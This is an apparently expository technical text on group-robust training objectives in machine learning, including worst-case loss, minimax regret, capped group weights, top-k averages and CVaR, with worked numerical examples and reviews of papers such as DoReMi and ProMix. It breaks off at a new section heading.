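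A minority may also supply too little data for anyone to learn what it wants. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) had a small language model write film reviews for a simulated majority that wanted short reviews and a minority that mainly wanted positive ones. As the minority's share of the data fell from 20% to 1%, its average score under MaxMin-RLHF, which uses the worst-case objective, fell from 0.673 to 0.590. A model trained with the true rewards scored 0.808. Averaging is also most likely to neglect a minority when its share of the data is small.

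The cause is estimation error, because MaxMin-RLHF fits each group's reward model on that group's data alone. The bound on that error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples. If the total number of examples is fixed, cutting a group's share from 20% to 1% multiplies the bound by about 4.5. Mukherjee and colleagues keep the max-min objective but let the groups share part of the reward model, which raised the minority's score to 0.725 at a 20% share and 0.687 at 1%. Their results on school mathematics problems are less regular. MaxMin-RLHF's minority score was 0.317 at a 15% share, 0.137 at 5% and 0.239 at 1%, and MaxMin-RLHF beat the shared version at 15% and 20%.

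### Comparing each group with its own best

A guarantee about the maximum sets the same standard for every group, that of the hardest one. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, offer a stronger guarantee, which compares each group's result with the best that a single policy could do for that group alone. For a fixed set of responses to one prompt, they find each group's best lottery, which is the set of probabilities for serving the responses that gives the group's members the highest average utility. A group's distortion is its utility from that lottery divided by its utility from the developer's actual policy, so a distortion of 1 means that the policy does as well for the group as its best lottery.

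Their method learns from one comparison per user and bounds the distortion of every listed group at once, even when the groups overlap. The bound depends on how reliably people choose the response they value more. At one reliability level the researchers tested, the bound approaches about 2.07 as data accumulate, and the worst group's measured distortion was 1.09.

That measurement comes from a study of 3,369 people, in six overlapping groups, who had rated four coffees. In the main version of the study, where people always choose the coffee they rated higher, the worst group's distortion was 1.08 under the new method, 1.28 under a standard method that learns one lottery for the whole population, and 1.12 when the coffees were served at random. The standard method raised average welfare but lowered it for several groups. Choosing at random did much worse in a second study, which used generated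 ratings of six answers to a science question. Its worst-group distortion there was 1.74, compared with 1.07 for the new method.

Sparse groups remain a problem, because the leading error term again grows by a factor of about 4.5 when a group's share falls from 20% to 1%. The method also requires the developer to know each user's groups at deployment. If the groups do not overlap, a developer who knows them can use both models, with A for group 10 at a loss of 0.30 and B for everyone else at a loss of 0.05. The largest loss is then the same as A's, and the average loss is 0.075, which is lower than either model's alone. Ranking A above B therefore matters only when the developer must use the same model for everyone.

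### Tests for accepting the ranking

Not knowing the mix of groups is a good reason to accept the worst-case ranking if the failing group's share could plausibly exceed the break-even share. The developer can compute the break-even share from the models being compared, and it may be one third or 92.6%, depending on the models. Each site needs its own calculation. At a clinic that serves only group 10, that group's share is 100%, so A is better than B there, though only by 0.02.

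A threshold can also justify the ranking. If a system is unusable for any group whose loss exceeds 0.31, A is the only model of the three that everyone can use. With a threshold of 0.35, both A and B pass, so the threshold gives no reason to choose A. With a threshold of 0.25, B is unusable for one group and A is unusable for all ten, but the worst-case objective ranks A first.

The remaining test is whether the developer owes something to each group. Patients whom a public hospital must treat can have a claim on the developer, unlike photographs of waterbirds on land. When an algorithm finds the worst-off group from the data, there is no obvious person to whom something is owed. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* that such a group may consist mainly of examples the model got wrong, which makes training sensitive to outliers.

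What the duty requires also matters. If A is already in use and the developer must not make any group worse off, B is ruled out, however much the other nine groups would gain. If the duty is to serve each group about as well as the available models allow, B falls short by 0.02 on one group, while A falls short by 0.25 on nine.

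## Finding out why one group has the highest loss

To judge how far a model falls short on a group, a developer needs to know the lowest loss that any available model could reach on that group. The worst-case objective doesn't include this figure, so a loss of 0.32 counts the same whether the lowest achievable loss is 0.30 or 0.05. Giving the group more weight could reduce its loss by at most 0.02 in the first case, but by as much as 0.27 in the second.

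### Four causes of a high loss

The model may fit the group poorly even though a lower loss is achievable. This is clearly true of model C, which has a loss of 0.80 on group 10, where models A and B reach 0.30 and 0.32. If there are no other models to compare, the developer can train the same kind of model on group 10's data alone and measure its loss on examples held back from training. If that loss is much lower than the shared model's, the shared model is fitting the group poorly.

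If the specialised model does no better, the group may be inherently noisy, meaning that the inputs do not determine the answer. A fair coin flip is the extreme case. The lowest achievable loss depends on the inputs the model receives as well as on the people in the group. Konti and colleagues consider two groups of patients from the same population, one of which has had all the other's tests and some more. They prove that the lowest achievable loss for the better-tested group is no higher than the other group's, as long as the model can ignore the extra tests.

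A group may also have the highest loss because its loss is on a larger scale. Measuring lengths in centimetres instead of metres multiplies every squared error by 10,000 without changing any prediction. In *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to imitate three specialised models, one each for mathematics, code and following instructions. The loss was the gap between the small model's word probabilities and the specialist's, and its typical size differed between specialists. A worst-case rule applied to the raw gaps eventually gave the whole training budget to code, while instruction-following, which had fallen furthest from its own best level, got almost nothing. One check is to score a trivial model, such as one that always predicts the group's average, on every group. If its losses differ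 between groups by a similar factor to the real model's, scale is a likely explanation.

Finally, the measured loss may be too high because the test sample is small. If B's error rate of 0.32 on group 10 comes from 1,000 people, its standard error is about 0.015. With 50 people it is about 0.066, more than three times the gap between A and B. Taking the maximum makes this worse because it picks out the group with the unluckiest sample. If ten groups all have a true error rate of 0.30 and the developer tests 50 people in each, the highest measured rate will be about 0.40 on average. The developer can check for this by computing a confidence interval or measuring the group again on fresh examples. The same kind of noise can make the group weights fluctuate during training, as in one of Chen and colleagues' runs, where the worst domain changed 52 times in 145 steps.

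A shortage of training examples, by contrast, makes the true loss on new examples high, as it did for waterbirds on land. A larger test set will only confirm that the loss is high.

### Excess loss, step by step

Excess loss is a group's loss minus a baseline for that group. If the baseline is the lowest loss that any available model can reach on the group, the excess is called regret. To compare models by their worst regret, a developer would:

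1. find the available model that does best on each group taken alone, and record its loss b_i;
2. compute R_i − b_i for every group, for each candidate model;
3. score each candidate by the largest of these differences;
4. choose the candidate with the lowest score.

The training algorithm in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations* (Mo, Tang and colleagues, 2024) first fits a separate model to each group. It then repeatedly computes the shared model's regret on every group and adjusts that model using group weights that depend on the regrets.

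The choice between A and B depends on the result of the first step. Suppose the best achievable loss on each of the first nine groups is 0.05, which gives A a regret of 0.25 there. If training on group 10 alone gives a loss of 0.30, B's worst regret is only 0.02, and B is clearly better. If it gives 0.05, B's worst regret is 0.27, and A is again better. The two models tie when the achievable loss on group 10 is 0.07. Subtracting a baseline therefore corrects for differences in difficulty between groups, but if all the groups are equally easy, ranking by regret gives the same order as ranking by loss.

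Subtracting a baseline from each group's loss doesn't affect training on the average loss, since it lowers the weighted mean by the same constant for every model. But it can change which group has the highest loss, because the baselines differ between groups.

For squared error, regret removes the noise exactly. Freni, Fries and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, suppose that the outcome in group i equals f_i(x), a function of the inputs, plus noise with mean zero and variance σ_i². The loss of a model f is then

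R_i(f) = E[(f_i(x) − f(x))²] + σ_i².

If f_i is among the available models, the best achievable loss is σ_i², and the regret is the first term alone. Adding noise to a group therefore raises its loss but not its regret. Minimising the worst regret can help even when the raw loss is what matters. *Worst-case low-rank approximations*, a 2026 study of compressing data from several sources into a few dimensions, found that when noise was unequal, this could give a lower worst-case reconstruction error than minimising that error directly.

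Regret also comes with a guarantee, proved by Freni and colleagues, that a model's regret on any mix of groups is at most its largest regret on a single group. This holds because no single model can do better on a mix than separate models, each specialized for one group. The best achievable average loss on the mix is therefore at least the weighted average of the baselines, so the regret on the mix is at most the weighted average of the group regrets. The developer can promise that the model's loss on any mix will be within a stated amount of the best model's loss. The worst-case objective instead limits the loss itself, so a customer who needs the loss to stay below a fixed limit will still prefer it.

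### Examples in both directions

Agarwal and Zhang show in their Proposition 1 that the worst-case choice can have large regret. Their example has two groups and two models, one that always predicts 0.3 and one that always predicts 0.6. The outcome is always 0.1 in the first group, and 0 or 1 with equal probability in the second. The loss is squared error.

| Prediction | Loss on the constant group | Loss on the coin group | Largest loss | Largest regret |
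|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The best achievable losses are 0.04 on the constant group and 0.26 on the coin group. Minimizing the worst-case loss leads to a prediction of 0.6, which lowers the coin group's loss by 0.03 and raises the constant group's by 0.21. Minimizing the maximum regret leads to a prediction of 0.3. Almost all of the coin group's loss is noise, since even predicting 0.5 would give that group a loss of 0.25.

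They also give a case where the worst-case objective arguably leads to a better choice. The case has three models and a small positive number ε, set here to 0.01.

| Model | Loss on group 1 | Loss on group 2 | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| f2 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| f3 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Minimax regret picks f2 because f3 is worse by 0.01 on group 1. This choice gives group 2 a loss of 0.50. The worst-case objective picks f3, which Agarwal and Zhang call "arguably the right choice". Taking the maximum of regrets therefore has the same defect as taking the maximum of losses.

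The choice also depends on f1, a model that neither objective would select. Without f1, the best achievable loss on group 1 would be 0.50 instead of zero, the largest regret of f3 would fall to 0.01, and f3 would be chosen by a wide margin. So a baseline is unreliable if it comes from a model that does well on one group only by doing badly on another. Agarwal and Zhang warn that such cases can arise in practice when the best models for different groups vary greatly, possibly because of overfitting.

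### Calibration terms

Regret is one member of a larger family. Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, write the objective as

the maximum, over groups i, of R_i − r_i,

where the developer chooses a calibration term r_i for each group. A larger r_i lets the group have a higher loss before it determines the maximum. Setting every r_i to zero gives the worst-case objective, and setting each to the best achievable loss gives worst-case regret, which they describe as simple but costly. The terms can also allow for sample size. Adding an amount to a group's measured training loss that shrinks as its number of examples grows gives small groups extra protection against overfitting.

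In the ten-group example, allowing group 10 a little over 0.02 more loss than the others is enough to put B ahead of A. Putting C ahead of A would require an allowance of more than 0.50, which would be much harder to defend to the people in group 10.

The 16 coins that share one prediction w show how much depends on what the developer subtracts. The loss on coin i, which gives 1 with probability μ_i, can be written as

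R_i(w) = (w − μ_i)² + μ_i(1 − μ_i).

The last term is the coin's noise, which is also the lowest achievable loss, reached at w = μ_i. The regret is therefore (w − μ_i)², the squared distance from the prediction to the coin's own probability. The probabilities run from 0.5 to 1, so the midpoint, w = 0.75, minimizes the largest distance. The worst regret there is 0.0625, for both the fair coin and the coin that always gives 1. At w = 0.5, which minimizes the worst-case loss, the worst regret is 0.25.

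| Baseline subtracted from each coin's loss | Chosen w | Loss on the fair coin | Average loss on the other fifteen | Average loss on all sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| Loss of always predicting 0 | 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| Best achievable loss | 0.75 | 0.3125 | 0.0975 | 0.1109 |
| Loss of the model with the lowest average loss | 0.903 | 0.4125 | 0.0658 | 0.0875 |

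Moving from 0.5 to 0.75 raises the fair coin's loss by 0.0625 and lowers the total loss of the other fifteen by about 2.29, more than 36 times as much.

The second row uses the loss of a null model that always predicts zero, which Freni and colleagues list as an alternative baseline. Here it again gives w = 0.5. Mo and colleagues explain that, in linear regression, this baseline pulls the solution towards the null model. If the inputs in one group carry no linear information about the outcome, the solution is the null model itself, however predictable the other groups are.

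In the last row, the reference is a model trained on the average, and the procedure returns that same model. Any other prediction would be worse than the reference on at least one coin, so its largest excess would be above zero. Słowik and Bottou prove a more general result. Suppose a model minimises some weighted average of the group losses, at least among nearby models. If the developer uses that model's losses as the calibration terms, the model also minimises the calibrated maximum among nearby models. A developer can therefore justify almost any trade-off between groups with suitable terms, and choosing them amounts to deciding which outcomes are acceptable.

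Regret limits that freedom by tying each term to something measurable, but outliers still matter. Mo and colleagues prove that in linear regression, if the inputs vary in the same way in every group, the minimax-regret solution is the centre of the smallest ellipsoid that encloses every group's best solution. For the coins, the ellipsoid is the interval from 0.5 to 1, and the fourteen coins between its ends don't affect its centre. A seventeenth coin that always gave 0 would extend the interval to 0 and move its centre to 0.5, where every coin has a loss of 0.25. So a single group that needs a very different prediction can bring back the uniformly mediocre model, even if that group has no noise.

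### ProMix: a test on robot data

In *ProMix*, Sima, Xue and Guo (2026) tested the effect of subtracting a baseline in a practical system. They wanted to decide how much weight to give each data source when training a robot to imitate demonstrations. Their groups, which they call domains, each combine a type of robot with a type of task.

Two imagined domains motivate the method. Domain A consists mostly of noisy demonstrations, and its loss is 0.90, which no model can get below. Domain B has a loss of 0.60 that can still fall to 0.20. A worst-case rule on raw losses puts all the weight on A, even though only B can improve. If a reference model has losses of 0.90 on A and 0.50 on B, the excess over the reference is zero on A and 0.10 on B, so a worst-case rule on excess losses puts all the weight on B.

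The real data were about 9,500 demonstrations in seven domains, taken from a public collection called Open X-Embodiment. Table wiping supplied half of them and cup stacking only 368. The method has three stages:

1. Train a small reference model, with 15 million trainable parameters, on an equal mix of the domains and freeze it.
2. Train a second model of the same design, called the proxy, from scratch. At each step, compute its excess loss over the reference on a batch from every domain, and raise the weights of the domains with the largest excess. A penalty keeps the weights from collapsing onto a few domains.
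3. Average the weights over the last 10,000 steps and use them, now fixed, to train the larger final model.

The researchers then ran the final models on physical robots, with 20 trials of each of 15 tasks and five training runs. The table gives results for models with 50 million parameters.

| Method of setting the weights | Average success | Success in the worst domain |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 68.4% | 51.4% |
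| ProMix without the reference model | 72.4% | 54.2% |
| ProMix | 76.2% | 68.5% |

Removing the reference model leaves a worst-case rule that targets the highest raw loss instead of the highest excess loss. This lowered average success by 3.8 points and success in the worst domain by 14.3 points, even though the raw-loss version had 50% more training steps for finding the weights. It still beat equal weights on both measures.

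Sima and colleagues attribute the drop to noisy domains taking weight away from those with room to improve. In the run without a reference, the weight did keep concentrating on one domain. But the comparison is between success rates, while the rule uses imitation losses, and a robot can succeed despite a high imitation loss. Part of the difference could come from this mismatch.

The search for weights took 11 hours of processor time, and the same weights also beat equal weights for a seven-billion-parameter model.

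### DoReMi and its successors

ProMix follows a method from language modelling. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) used a reference model and a proxy model, each with 280 million parameters, to set the mix of training text for a model with eight billion. The idea of subtracting a reference loss came from two earlier methods. Oren and colleagues (2019) used a very simple word-pair model as the reference, and Mindermann and colleagues (2022) used excess loss to select individual training examples. Xie and colleagues gave the reference the same size and design as the proxy so that the two models' losses would be on a similar scale.

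They tested the method on The Pile, a public collection of text in 22 domains. The method raised the share of general web text from 11% to 61% and cut the share of biomedical articles from PubMed Central from 11% to 0.5%. The large model nevertheless predicted text better in all 22 domains than a model trained on the original mix. It scored 6.5 percentage points higher on average across five language tasks and reached the original model's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. The researchers suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable domains both need few examples, and that training on the domains in between helps with the rest. If so, there was much less of a trade-off between these domains than there is between the coins.

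They also tried each term of the excess loss separately. Using only the proxy's loss favours the hardest domains, and using only the negative of the reference's loss favours the easiest. Neither gave the same gain as the full excess loss.

DoReMi's success is stronger evidence for the domain weights it finds than for the model trained to minimise the worst excess loss. At one billion parameters, the proxy model trained on that objective did worse than an ordinarily trained baseline in all 22 domains. A model of the same size, trained in the ordinary way on the data mix the proxy had found, did better than the baseline in 19.

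In robotics, Re-Mix later applied the same approach to imitation learning, but it trains the reference and proxy at close to the final model's size. ProMix reached a similar average success rate with a search that needed less compute. In language modelling, many developers now fit a function that predicts performance from the mix, an approach that *Olmix* (2026) describes as extensively used. For example, *CausalMix* (2026) explains that RegMix trains many small models on different mixes, fits a regression to the results, and uses the mix with the best predicted performance. This goal differs from protecting the domain with the largest excess loss.

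In *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026) report that DoReMi's weights fluctuate sharply during training and may not settle until most of the data has been used. They also find that the ranking of domains on a small amount of data can reverse with ten times as much, which undermines RegMix's assumption that rankings carry over. *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that DoReMi and RegMix need retraining whenever the datasets change. DoReMi is still a standard baseline, including in *CausalMix*.

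### Errors in the baseline

Nobody knows a group's best achievable loss in advance, and an estimate that is too high hides how much the model could still improve on that group. In the ProMix example, the reference has a loss of 0.50 on domain B, but 0.20 is achievable. A proxy with a loss of 0.60 therefore has a true regret of 0.40 but a measured excess of only 0.10. Once the proxy's loss falls to 0.45, its excess on B is −0.05, while its excess on the hopeless domain A is still zero. Unless something limits how far the weights can concentrate, they will all move to A, even though more than half of B's remaining loss could still be removed. Sima and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a reference that is competent on every domain.

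A reference model trained to minimise average loss is especially likely to be weak on the groups where the developer most needs a good one. If it does badly on a small group, a new model that does equally badly has no excess loss there. Training a reference on the small group alone avoids this, but the group may have too few examples to train a good model. A shared model that learns from related groups might do better, so the specialised model's loss could also be too high a baseline. The developer can check by training the specialised model on a quarter, half and then all of the group's data. If the loss is still falling steeply at the end, more data would probably lower it further.

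Konti and colleagues estimate the baselines for their patient groups by nested cross-validation. They divide a group's patients into several parts and hold one out. They choose the type of model by a second round of cross-validation on the remaining parts, because choosing and scoring a model on the same patients would make the estimate too optimistic. They then train the chosen model on those remaining parts and measure its loss on the patients held out. They repeat this for each part and average the losses.

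They then lower each baseline by a margin based on its statistical uncertainty, which is larger for smaller groups. If two groups both have an estimated baseline of 0.20, with margins of 0.08 and 0.01, a model with equal losses on both will have 0.07 more excess on the group with the larger margin. This can give small groups unnecessary attention, but it reduces the risk of overlooking them. Only differences between the groups' baseline errors matter, because an error shared by all the baselines shifts every excess equally.

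### Noise that better data would remove

Even a perfect estimate of the best achievable loss applies only to the current data and available models. Suppose a clinic uses an old scanner for one group of patients, and no model can get below a loss of 0.30 on its blurred images. A model that reaches 0.30 has zero regret on that group, so training will shift to other groups. The patients still get wrong answers just as often, and a new scanner might help them more than any change to the objective.

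Konti and colleagues' result on medical tests has the same implication. If doctors order fewer tests for one group, this alone can raise the group's achievable loss, and using regret means treating the difference as unavoidable. A developer can look for removable noise by collecting better inputs for a small sample of the group, or by asking several experts to label the same cases. If the experts agree with one another but not with the recorded labels, the recorded labels are wrong.

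Słowik and Bottou recommend first finding the best achievable loss for each group in isolation and deciding whether those losses are acceptable. If they are not, the developer should find out why, for instance whether the data are insufficient or the model is inadequate, and fix the problem before training a shared model. They recommend using the losses as calibration terms only after these steps. In the scanner example, the developer would decide whether 0.30 is good enough for those patients before subtracting it.

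## Capping the weight any group can receive

Subtracting a baseline changes which group the adversary picks, but the adversary can still put all its weight on one group. A cap on any single group's weight prevents this and does not require an estimate of each group's best achievable loss.

### From a cap to a top-k average

For m groups and a cap c, the capped simplex is the set of group weights with

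q_i ≥ 0, q_1 + … + q_m = 1, and q_i ≤ c for every group i.

With m groups, a cap of 1 leaves the full simplex, and a cap of 1/m leaves only equal weights. If the cap were below 1/m, the weights could not sum to one. With three groups and a cap of 1/2, the capped simplex is a smaller triangle whose corners are the midpoints of the full triangle's sides. At each corner, two groups have weight 1/2 each and the third has none.

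Zhang and colleagues set the cap at 1/k, where k is a whole number. The adversary then maximizes the objective by giving weight 1/k to each of the k groups with the largest losses, so the objective equals the mean of those k losses, called the top-k average. To prove this, let t be the k-th largest loss and let (x)_+ = max(x, 0).

1. Because the weights sum to one, the weighted sum of the losses equals t plus the sum of q_i(R_i − t) over all groups.
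2. Because no q_i exceeds 1/k, this is at most t plus 1/k times the sum of (R_i − t)_+.
3. Only groups with the k largest losses can lie above t, so the bound in step 2 equals t + (the sum of the k largest losses − kt)/k. The t cancels, leaving the mean of the k largest losses.
4. Giving 1/k to each of those k groups reaches the bound.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) reaches the same kind of result through geometry. The weighted sum is linear in the weights, so it has a maximum at a corner of the set of allowed weights, and each corner spreads the weight evenly over k items. With ten groups and k = 2, there are 45 corners, one for each pair of groups.

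The cap need not be 1/k. Starting with the highest-loss group, the adversary gives each group the full cap until less than that remains, and the next group gets the remainder. With a cap of 0.4, the two worst groups get 0.4 each and the third-worst gets 0.2.

### The ten groups under a cap

Model A has a loss of 0.30 on all ten groups, so it scores 0.30 under any cap. Models B and C have a loss of 0.05 on nine groups, and 0.32 and 0.80 respectively on the tenth. The adversary gives group 10 the full cap c, and it makes no difference how it divides the rest among nine equal losses. The scores are therefore

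B: 0.05 + 0.27c,

C: 0.05 + 0.75c.

B beats A at any cap below 0.926, and C beats A at any cap below one third. These thresholds are the break-even shares for group 10, because a cap of c prevents the adversary from giving that group a share above c.

| k | Cap | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.320 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.185 | 0.425 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.300 | 0.140 | 0.300 |
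| 4 | 0.25 | 0.300 | 0.1175 | 0.2375 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.300 | 0.077 | 0.125 |

Moving from k = 1 to k = 2 puts B well ahead of A. It also keeps C in last place, which suits a developer who wants B but won't accept an error rate as high as C's on group 10. At k = 3, C ties with A. At k = 4, which caps each group's weight at 0.25, both B and C rank ahead of A, although C is still wrong about four in five people in group 10.

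Capping a group's weight does not limit how high its loss can be. A model that makes no mistakes on nine groups and is wrong about everyone in the tenth has a top-k average of 1/k, so it beats A when k is 4 or more. In general, if the uniformly mediocre model has an error rate of a, a model that fails one group completely can rank above it whenever k is greater than 1/a.

The cap also determines how much the other groups must improve to offset a higher loss on the worst group. Suppose group 10 has the highest loss and the other nine have equal losses. If group 10's loss rises by d under a cap of c, the score stays the same only if the loss on each of the others falls by dc/(1 − c). That is d at a cap of 0.5 and a third of d at a cap of 0.25. Under the equally weighted average, it is a ninth of d. With the full simplex, no fall is large enough.

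The gains must also reach the groups that receive weight. With k = 2, if one of the nine groups keeps its old loss, it receives the second half of the weight, and the improvements on the other eight do not affect the objective.

For the same reason, the original defect returns when k groups, rather than one, are slightly worse off than under A. A model with a loss of 0.32 on two groups and 0.05 on the other eight has an average loss of 0.104, about a third of A's. But its top-2 average is 0.32, so A ranks above it. Similar cases exist for any k below m.

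Mixing the top-k average with the ordinary average gives every group some weight. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) shows that such a mixture is equivalent to setting both a lower and an upper limit on each weight. With equal parts of the ordinary average and the top-2 average, each of the ten groups gets a weight between 0.05 and 0.30. The model with two slightly worse groups then scores 0.212 and beats A.

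### The sixteen coins

The ten-group example compares models that are already trained. The example of the 16 coins, which share one prediction w, shows how a cap affects training. Coin i gives 1 with probability μ_i, and its loss is w² + μ_i(1 − 2w).

For w above 0.5, the k worst coins are therefore the k with the smallest probabilities. If M is the mean of those k probabilities, the top-k average is

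w² − 2wM + M,

which is lowest at w = M. For k = 2, M is the mean of 0.5 and 0.86, or 0.68. For k = 5 it is the mean of 0.5, 0.86, 0.87, 0.88 and 0.89, or 0.8.

| k | Chosen w | Loss on the fair coin | Average loss on the other fifteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.2824 | 0.1276 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.3400 | 0.0820 |
| 16 | 0.903 | 0.4125 | 0.0658 |

Most of the benefit comes from going from k = 1 to k = 2, which lowers the total loss of the other fifteen coins by about 57 times as much as it raises the fair coin's loss. This ratio is about 12 from k = 2 to k = 5 and about 3 from k = 5 to k = 16.

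With k = 2, the model depends only on the fair coin and the coin that gives 1 with probability 0.86. If the other fourteen coins always gave 1, the prediction would still be 0.68. The cap works well here because the second-worst coin resembles the fourteen that the objective ignores.

The minimax-regret prediction of 0.75 lies between the solutions for k = 3 and k = 4. Adding a seventeenth coin that always gives 0 makes the two methods differ more. The minimax-regret prediction falls to 0.5. The top-k average also gives 0.5 for k up to 3, because two unusual coins can then receive most of the weight, but its prediction rises to 0.5575 at k = 4 and 0.622 at k = 5.

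A developer can also cap the weights on excess losses. In Agarwal and Zhang's example with three models, minimax regret selects f2, which has a regret of 0.50 on both groups, over f3, which has regrets of 0.51 and zero. Any cap below 0.98 reverses that choice. At a cap of 0.5, the worst-case weighted regret is 0.255 for f3 and 0.50 for f2.

### Outlier groups

Soma and colleagues include the cap in their family of robust objectives, generalised group DRO. They write the cap as 1/(αm), where α is a fraction between 0 and 1 (their symbol is p). The objective is then the average loss on the worst fraction α of the groups. If α = k/m, this is the top-k average.

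The argument for the cap is that it can keep outlier groups from making the worst-case objective trivial. If outliers make up a smaller fraction of the groups than α, the worst fraction α must include some ordinary groups, so their losses also affect training. Suppose 3 of 100 groups have random labels and every model has a loss of 0.9 on them. With α = 0.02, the objective averages two groups. Both may be outliers, in which case all models tie at 0.9. With α = 0.05, it averages five groups. The three outliers add the same 0.54 to every model's score, so the ranking depends on the losses on the two worst ordinary groups.

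The outliers drop out of the comparison only because every model has the same loss on them. The fair coin's loss does depend on the prediction, so it still lowers w from 0.903 to 0.68 when k = 2.

A more drastic remedy is to ignore the very worst losses. *Contextures* (2025) describes a method that does this for individual examples. It leaves out the worst ones, which may be outliers, and puts the weight on the next-worst fraction. Doing the same with groups would be dangerous, because leaving out the worst group would give C a score of 0.05, the same as B, and hide the failure that the worst-case objective was meant to expose. A developer would first need independent evidence, such as relabelled examples, that the group's data are faulty.

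### Weights that depend on rank

The maximum, the top-k average and the equally weighted average all belong to a family that Soma and colleagues call the weighted ranking of group losses. The designer fixes a list of rank weights a_1 ≥ a_2 ≥ … ≥ a_m that are non-negative and sum to one. The objective sorts the group losses from largest to smallest and computes

a_1 × (largest loss) + a_2 × (second-largest loss) + … + a_m × (smallest loss).

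This is also a worst case over a set of group weights. The adversary can assign the listed weights to the groups in any order, or use any mixture of such assignments. It maximizes the weighted sum of losses by giving the largest weight to the group with the largest loss, the second-largest weight to the group with the second-largest loss, and so on, because swapping the weights of two groups that are out of order never lowers the sum.

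The list (1, 0, …, 0) gives the maximum, and a list with 1/k in the first k places and zeros after that gives the top-k average. A list that falls gradually avoids the sharp cut after the k-th group. With ten groups and weights in the proportions 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1, model B scores 0.099, C scores 0.186, and the model with two slightly worse groups scores 0.143. All three scores are better than A's 0.30, so a gradual list, like a cap, can rank C above A despite C's severe failure.

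If every rank weight is positive, a model that dominates another gets a strictly better score. The maximum can give two such models the same score, and so can the top-k average when k is less than m.

As the list of weights falls more steeply, the weighted ranking approaches lexicographic order, the tie-breaking rule of Diana and colleagues. How steep the list must be depends on the models. Lexicographic order ranks A above B, but the weighted ranking does so only if a_1 exceeds 0.926. If each weight is a tenth of the one before, a_1 is about 0.9 and B still ranks higher. If each is a hundredth of the one before, a_1 is about 0.99 and A ranks higher. Even with that list, a model with no loss on nine groups and 0.3001 on the tenth would rank above A, whereas lexicographic order would rank it below. A fixed list can therefore match lexicographic order for some sets of models but not for all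 possible ones.

### Conditional value at risk

In finance, the average loss over the worst fraction α of outcomes is called conditional value at risk (CVaR), where α is the tail share. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) notes that CVaR approaches the largest loss as the tail share shrinks to zero and the ordinary mean as it grows to one. For N equally weighted losses and a tail share of k/N, CVaR equals the average of the k largest losses. Some papers use α for the tail share and others use it for one minus the tail share, so α = 0.9 in one paper can mean the same as α = 0.1 in another.

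Williamson and Menon (2019), in *Fairness risk measures*, applied the idea to groups. They assign each person their group's loss and treat the loss of a randomly drawn person as a random variable. Its mean is the ordinary average loss, and its CVaR is the average over the fraction α of the population with the highest assigned losses.

The usual formula comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev, and *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) gives it as

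CVaR = the minimum, over all numbers t, of t + (1/α) × the mean of (L − t)_+,

where L is the loss. It matches the bound in step 2 of the proof above. For model C and α = 0.4, the minimum is at t = 0.05. Only group 10, with a tenth of the population, is above t, so the result is 0.05 + (0.1 × 0.75)/0.4 = 0.2375, the same as the top-4 average.

A more intuitive definition can fail when many groups have the same loss. It is the average of all losses at or above the threshold that separates the worst fraction α of groups from the rest. For C with α = 0.4, the threshold is 0.05, and every group's loss is at least that high. This definition therefore averages all ten groups and gives 0.125 instead of 0.2375. The formula with t gives the correct value with or without ties.

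Williamson and Menon call a model perfectly fair if all its group losses are equal, a standard that A meets and B does not. Their objective adds a penalty for unequal losses to the average loss, and CVaR is a special case of it. At α = 0.4, C has an average loss of 0.125 and a penalty of 0.1125, for a total of 0.2375. A has an average loss of 0.30 and no penalty. CVaR therefore prefers C, because its lower average outweighs its penalty.

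CVaR can also reduce the number of samples an audit needs when there are many groups. In *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*, Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023) consider groups formed by combining attributes such as sex, race and age. Each extra two-valued attribute doubles the number of groups, so 20 of them give more than a million. The researchers measure how far each group's result is from the average. They prove that, with randomly sampled people, checking whether the largest gap is zero or above a threshold requires samples in proportion to the number of groups. For the CVaR of the gaps, at a fixed tail share and threshold, the required sample grows at most with the square root of the number of groups. A million groups would then multiply the required sample by about a thousand instead of a million.

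The saving comes from using a less strict test. The CVaR of the gaps is never larger than the largest gap, so a model that fails the CVaR test also fails the test on the largest gap. But a model can pass the CVaR test and still treat one small group very badly, which is why Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe their measure as more lenient.

CVaR depends on the worst part of the data, so errors there can affect it greatly. *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2010) compares ways of choosing a portfolio from 300 months of past returns on ten assets. One method caps weights in the same way, but on months instead of groups. On the original data, it came close to the exact solution, which took far longer to compute. After random changes of up to 2% to each return, its results shifted substantially, while those of a more conservative method barely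 moved. Group losses are averages over many people, so they should be steadier than returns from single months, but a small group's measured loss can still be far off.

### Splitting a group

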